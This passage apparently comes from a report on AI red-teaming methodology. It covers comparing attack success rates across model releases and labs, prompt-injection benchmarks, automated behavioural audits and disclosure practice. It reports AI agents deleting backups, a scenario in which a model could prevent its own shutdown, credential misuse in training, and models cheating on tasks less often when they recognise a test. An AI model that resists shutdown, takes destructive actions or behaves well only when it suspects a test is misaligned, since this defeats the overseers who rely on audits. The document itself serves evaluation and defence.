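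Realistic resources don't make a scenario convincing if the scenario itself is suspicious. In an audit where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with the real resources. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources brought it to 19.3%. Real conversations can also look like tests. The judge tended to pick harmful requests from actual users as the tests, and when it rated transcripts individually, it sometimes confidently labelled ordinary coding sessions as tests. So a target may also behave better with some real users because it suspects a test, and an audit it never suspected would overstate the failure rate for them.

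### Why misuse needs a different reference

A security team could object that a failure rate corrected for ordinary use doesn't measure the risk from misuse. Someone who knows that a full disk can make the agent delete backups will fill the disk every time. That person will see a failure rate of 30%, so the reweighted rate of 0.13% would dangerously understate the risk.

Attackers can also make rare prompts common. A prompt that one customer in ten million would write by chance can spread overnight if somebody posts it online. Jones and colleagues forecast misuse only by attackers who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers may. They also criticize searches that optimize prompts, because these can find failures too rare to come up in practice. That objection is good for accidental failures but weak for deliberate attacks.

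The tester's raw 27% also doesn't apply to attackers unless their skill, access and budgets are similar to the tester's. For attackers, the company needs the reachability estimate from its audit, which it should keep separate from the rate for ordinary customers. In a month with a million ordinary conversations and 100 by attackers who know about the full disk, it should expect about 1,300 accidental deletions and 30 deliberate ones. The 30 would barely change a combined rate, but they may do more damage because the attackers choose whose backups to delete.

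## Comparing results across model releases and laboratories

Suppose the company releases a new version of its coding agent and improves its tester at about the same time. The old tester reached 20% of goals against the old agent, and the improved tester reaches 25% against the new agent. The company then runs the improved tester on the old agent, and it reaches 35%. With the same tester, the success rate fell from 35% to 25%, so the new agent is harder to break, even though the rise from 20% to 25% made it seem less safe.

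| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old tester | 20% | not yet run |
| Improved tester | 35% | 25% |

Running the improved tester on the old agent is an anchor run, a test that connects two sets of results by keeping either the tester or the target the same. The company can do a second anchor run by testing the new agent with the old tester. If tester strength and target vulnerability add up on the log-odds scale, the old tester should reach about 13% of goals in that run. A result near 13% would mean the measured improvement is about the same with either tester. A result of 3% would mean the new agent is unusually good at resisting the old tester, perhaps because its developers trained it on that tester's attacks.

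### Frozen testers and long chains

A developer that changes its tester at every release and reruns only the previous model can compare neighbouring releases well but distant ones badly. With 200 goals, the drop from 35% to 25% is an improvement of 0.48 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.22. Comparing the first release with the sixth means adding up five such comparisons. If each is equally precise, the standard error grows to 0.49, about as large as the improvement from one release to the next. The developer can avoid this by also rerunning one or two much older models in every round of tests.

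A developer can also keep a frozen tester, whose model version, instructions, tools and budget never change, so that every release has a result from the same tester. But developers may train against a frozen tester, even accidentally, if transcripts of old audits end up in the training data. The frozen tester's success rate will then fall with each release while a new tester's does not. A frozen tester may also become too weak to reach any goals, and the developer can't tell from two rates of 0% which target is safer. The developer should therefore run a current tester as well and treat a growing gap between the two success rates as a warning.

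Outside auditors can't keep using the same tester if it is built on a commercial model that the provider updates or withdraws, and they lose access to an old target when its developer retires it. Building the tester on downloadable weights solves the first problem but not the second.

Another way to deal with ageing tests is to replace them regularly. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues run existing attacks on a small set of development models to create a pool of prompts, then select an effective subset as a benchmark that evaluators can easily update. Each update makes the test harder to train against but also changes what it measures, so the evaluator has to retest the old models.

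### A stronger attacker and a reversed ranking

Published results show how much a change of tester can matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers tests of prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or web page. The tests of coding agents used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan.

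Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. It later built a stronger version by training for longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports both versions' results on the same four models. These are the figures with extended reasoning on and without the safeguards designed for prompt injection:

| Target | Older attacker: attempts | Older attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
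|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |

Opus 5 was the second most robust of the four models against the older attacker and the least robust against the stronger one. Fable 5.1 did considerably better than Opus 5 when both faced the stronger attacker. Comparing the older attacker's 2.7% success rate on Opus 5 with the stronger attacker's 56.9% on Fable 5.1 would instead make the newer model look about 21 times worse.

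Each pair of figures gives the two ends of a success curve. Every scenario had the same number of attempts, so the share of successful attempts estimates ASR@1, and the share of scenarios with at least one success is ASR@200. Against the stronger attacker, the 200-attempt figures are almost all at the maximum, so they barely distinguish the models. The tables omit results for the budgets in between, which matter most to a company that would block an attacker after ten or twenty tries.

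The figures also compare whole systems rather than the named models alone, because a classifier that looks for cybersecurity misuse diverted many of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Among requests that received a valid response in the older attacker's test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1, 57% of those sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5. In the stronger attacker's test, all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. Those requests are not a fair sample, because the classifier had already removed the ones it rated most suspicious. It's therefore hard to tell how the four models would rank alone.

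Turning on the prompt-injection safeguards changes the order again. With the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 then has the lowest attack success rate at 12.8%, followed by Sonnet 5 at 15.8%, Opus 5 at 18.2% and Fable 5 at 34.1%. These are the relevant figures for a company that will use the safeguards.

Anthropic describes the test as highly permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and risk detection with each attempt. So 90.9% does not predict how often real attacks would succeed, but it is a reason to be cautious about the 2.7%. The same caution applies to an earlier result. In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a coding environment. Only running the stronger attacker on Opus 4.6 could show whether that model was robust or the earlier attacker was weak.

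Configuration errors can make old figures misleading too. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used reasoning, because the default setting had changed for newer models. Anthropic also corrected the model's name on several charts two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone who copies a number from a card should note the date of that version.

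### When the test itself grows

Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of prompt injections collected in public competitions. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% for the same model. By then, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the results included answers from fallback models.

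Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the enlarged benchmark. That looks like half the risk of Opus 5 if we use the July figure for Opus 5, but it is about a fifth if we use the September figure. Rerunning Opus 5 made the second comparison possible.

Anthropic made room for the new material by dropping some older models from the results. Competitors had designed attacks for those models, which made them look worse than models that had never been in a competition. Leaving the older models out removes this bias, but it also removes reference points for comparing releases. A developer could instead report those models separately, or test them only on attacks designed for other models.

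The same problem occurs when developers count bad behaviour during training. Anthropic screened training episodes for misuse of passwords and other credentials. In a fixed set of environments that the earliest models had also used, the screening flagged every model in less than 0.01% of episodes and never flagged Mythos 5.1. Over its full training mix, which included newer environments, Mythos 5.1's rate was 0.43%. Comparing that rate with an older model's rate in the fixed set would show at least a 40-fold increase due to the different environments. The older models never trained in the newer environments, so we don't know whether they would have behaved any better there.

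### Anthropic's automated behavioral audit

Anthropic's broadest adaptive test is its automated behavioral audit, in which an AI tester probes the target in simulated scenarios, much as Petri does. For the September card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions per model, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions. The testers were Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it with reduced safety training, and they could connect the target to real tools on isolated computers. Mythos 5 was also the judge and scored each transcript on several dozen dimensions.

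The audit had changed a lot since the spring. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the April 2026 version, reports 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. In the September charts, every model, including the earlier ones, is scored on the same number of sessions, which avoids this problem. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. As with Petri, the scores are useful mainly for such comparisons.

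The comparison isn't entirely fair, even though the testers and judge were the same throughout. Mythos 5 was one of the models compared, so it helped to test itself and judged its own conduct. Both testers were also versions of one model. Running a sample of the scenarios with a tester from another developer could show whether the choice of testers affected the ranking.

Anthropic lists seven blind spots in the audit:

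- scenarios that differ from real use
- flaws in the sandbox that reveal the test
- very long conversations
- work alongside other AI agents
- languages other than English
- misbehaviour that follows a jailbreak
- impossible tasks

Behaviour that the audit misses affects the ranking only if the models differ in it. For example, if Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were equally prone to misbehave in Hindi, testing mainly in English would understate the problem in both but leave their order unchanged. Anthropic also discussed internally whether the audit misses behaviours too rare to characterize in any feasible number of sessions, which it regards as a general limit of behavioural testing.

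### Releases that differ in recognizing tests

Comparing releases is harder if the newer model is better at recognizing a test. Anthropic examined this for Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed the audit transcripts, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being in a test. A score of 6 means that the awareness seemed to influence a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to results quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

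cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without one, a better audit score for a newer model could reflect better behaviour, greater caution during tests or both.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 thus cheated 23 percentage points less than Fable 5.1 without the line and 46 points less with it. An auditor whose tests are easy to recognize could therefore report twice the improvement that an auditor with subtler tests would.

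The work took a couple of days and the chart covers one environment, so peralice calls it very tentative. But it suggests a simple check, which is to run part of each comparison with a line telling the model it is being tested. If the line changes the gap between two releases a lot, the auditor should report both gaps and trust neither as an estimate for ordinary use.

### Comparisons between laboratories

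Developers choose different tests, so the numbers in their system cards rarely measure the same thing. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's 96% rate of preventing prompt injections in tool use with Fujitsu's finding that about 20% of injections worked on GPT-5, and with a score of 0.86 from OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's score measures whether a model follows the right instructions when two sources conflict. VentureBeat acknowledges that the metrics and attacks differ, but still takes the gap as a sign that Anthropic has hardened its agents. The figures can't support that inference, because Fujitsu's attacks might have worked just as often on Anthropic's model.

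Gray Swan's benchmark comes closer to a fair comparison because it uses the same attacks on models from several developers. The best model from outside Anthropic was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic notes that its own models ran without special protection against prompt injection, and it believes the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, with or without additional safeguards. Qwen 3.8 wasn't tested on the scenarios in which an agent controls a graphical interface, where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 happened, so its score may be too low for a direct comparison. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 1.0% and 24%, but they could matter when comparing models with similar scores.

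Reviewers can also compare what developers disclose. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviews the June card alongside four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are, and doesn't evaluate the models. That separation is sensible because a card's level of detail doesn't show whether the model is safe.

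In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could run. OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, partly because it had different access to the two companies' models. Its greater familiarity with its own models could make them look worse, but it had probably already fixed many of the failures that its own tests reveal, which would make them look better.

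A crossed design would have required both laboratories to test both companies' models with the same goals and budgets. An open tool such as Petri makes this easier. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section titled "External comparisons using Petri", separate from the results of its internal audit.

### What a shared harness fixes

Researchers have been building common test set-ups for several years. *JailbreakBench* (Chao et al., 2024) provides 100 harmful behaviours with a fixed threat model, system prompts and scoring method. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) applies the same idea to attacks. It uses AI agents to turn papers about attacks into working programs, which all run in one harness, the software that carries out a test and scores it. The researchers reproduced 30 published attacks, usually with success rates close to those originally reported.

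Fang and colleagues built the system because datasets, harnesses and judging methods differed so much between papers that their success rates were hard to compare. Reproducing a paper's result checks that the program implements the attack correctly. Running all 30 attacks with the same goals and judge then shows how much of the difference in success rates between papers came from the attacks. However, the harness can't keep old attacks effective against new models. If a new model resists all 30, its developer may have trained it on those attacks, and a tester that adapts to the new model may still break it.

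Laboratories that keep their own harnesses can still make their judges agree more closely. Huang et al. (2026), in *GuidedBench*, gave judges detailed guidelines for each harmful question and found that this reduced the variance between judges by at least 76%. Like setting a judge's temperature to zero, this makes scores easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate.

### What official rules require

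The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets standards for how hard developers should test their most advanced models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's capabilities and tendencies. Their testing should match the abilities of likely misusers and the tools the model will have once deployed. They also report their evaluations to the AI Office, including the resources their test teams had and random samples of inputs and outputs.

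These rules should discourage weak testing, but they don't make results comparable. Two companies could both comply while using state-of-the-art testers with different goals and budgets. The Code doesn't require them to run a common tester or to rerun old models. Companies also send the full reports to the AI Office rather than the public, so a customer may see much less than the regulator. In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary, so it can recommend good documentation but can't require two laboratories to use the same budget.

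### A reporting list with an invented example

To let others compare results, an auditor should report the 12 items below. The example, which is invented, completes the comparison of the two coding agents from the start of this section, with 200 goals for each pairing of tester and agent. Its figures are for the improved tester unless otherwise noted.

| Item | Invented audit | Essential for ranking models? |
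|---|---|---|
| Claim | Within 50 target calls, the tester reaches fewer goals against the new agent than the old one | Yes |
| Goals | 200 destructive actions, chosen before testing; 150 public and 50 private | Yes |
| Target configuration | Same system prompt, tools, command filter and sampling settings for both agents | Yes |
| Tester and its prior knowledge | AI tester, fixed version; staff spent 120 hours refining its instructions on the old agent and none on the new one | Yes |
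| Adaptation rule | Sees every reply and may rewind; no memory between searches | Yes |
| Budget spent | Average of 37 calls per goal on the old agent and 41 on the new, including abandoned branches | Yes |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first failure that a person confirms, or at 50 calls | Yes |
| Judge error by target | People rejected 12 of 82 flags on the old agent and 21 of 71 on the new; they found no missed failures in 50 unflagged searches per agent | Yes |
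| Success curve | At 1, 5, 20 and 50 calls: 6%, 15%, 27% and 35% on the old agent; 4%, 10%, 18% and 25% on the new | Only for a ranking at more than one budget |
| Positive control | Found a planted flaw in 17 of 20 searches | No, but essential for a clean result |
| Anchor runs | Old tester: 20% on the old agent and 13% on the new | Yes, if the tester has changed |
| Transcripts | All 800 searches open to independent reviewers; 40 published with working attacks removed | No, but needed to check the other items |

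The 95% confidence interval for the drop from 35% to 25% is roughly 1 to 19 percentage points, if we treat the two sets of searches as independent. The new agent is probably harder for this tester to break, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The success curves don't cross, and the old tester's result on the new agent matches the additive model's prediction.

The judge's errors also affect the comparison. Flags fell by 13%, from 82 to 71, while confirmed failures fell by 29%, from 70 to 50, so an auditor who relied on the judge's flags would have missed about half of the improvement.

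The main weakness of the comparison is that staff spent 120 hours refining the tester's instructions on the old agent, which may explain part of that agent's higher failure rate. The old tester gave the same ordering, but this adds little support if it was also developed on the old agent. The company could spend another 120 hours preparing a tester on the new agent and run it on both. If the old agent still failed more often, the claim would be much stronger.

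The list marks the positive control as optional for a ranking because a mediocre tester can still show that one target is easier to break than another.

### What disclosure costs

Most of the list is easy to publish. Software can log calls, rewinds and stopping points automatically, and a table of success rates gives an attacker little practical help. Human labels and anchor runs cost more to produce. In the invented example, anchor runs make up 400 of the 800 searches if we count the old tester's results on both agents.

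Publishing a working attack saves the next attacker the work of preparing it. An auditor should therefore give such prompts to the developer and withhold them from publication until a fix is in place, and perhaps afterwards if they might work on other models. Chao and colleagues published a repository of adversarial prompts, expecting the benefits to outweigh the harm. The argument for publishing is strongest for attacks that are already public and weakest for a new attack on a widely used model.

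Publishing test materials can also make the results less reliable. Developers can train models on the public goals, deliberately or by accident, and a model trained on many audit transcripts may become better at recognizing an audit. Keeping 50 goals private helps detect this, because a success rate that falls on the public goals but not on the private ones suggests that the model has learned the public goals.

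When an auditor keeps all its transcripts secret, outsiders have to take its word that the judge was right and that the tester didn't do most of the misbehaving itself. Independent reviewers with full access, such as a government institute bound by confidentiality, can check both without releasing the attacks. The reviewers should choose which transcripts to read, because the auditor could leave out unfavorable ones.

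Developers also have a commercial reason to publish only results from weak attackers. Anthropic published a 90.9% success rate for Opus 5 from an attacker that Gray Swan had deliberately made stronger. A competitor that stopped at a weak attacker could publish 2.7% and appear far safer. Customers who compare headline rates reward weak testing. They can avoid this by asking each developer for results from the same outside tester, with the same goals and budget.
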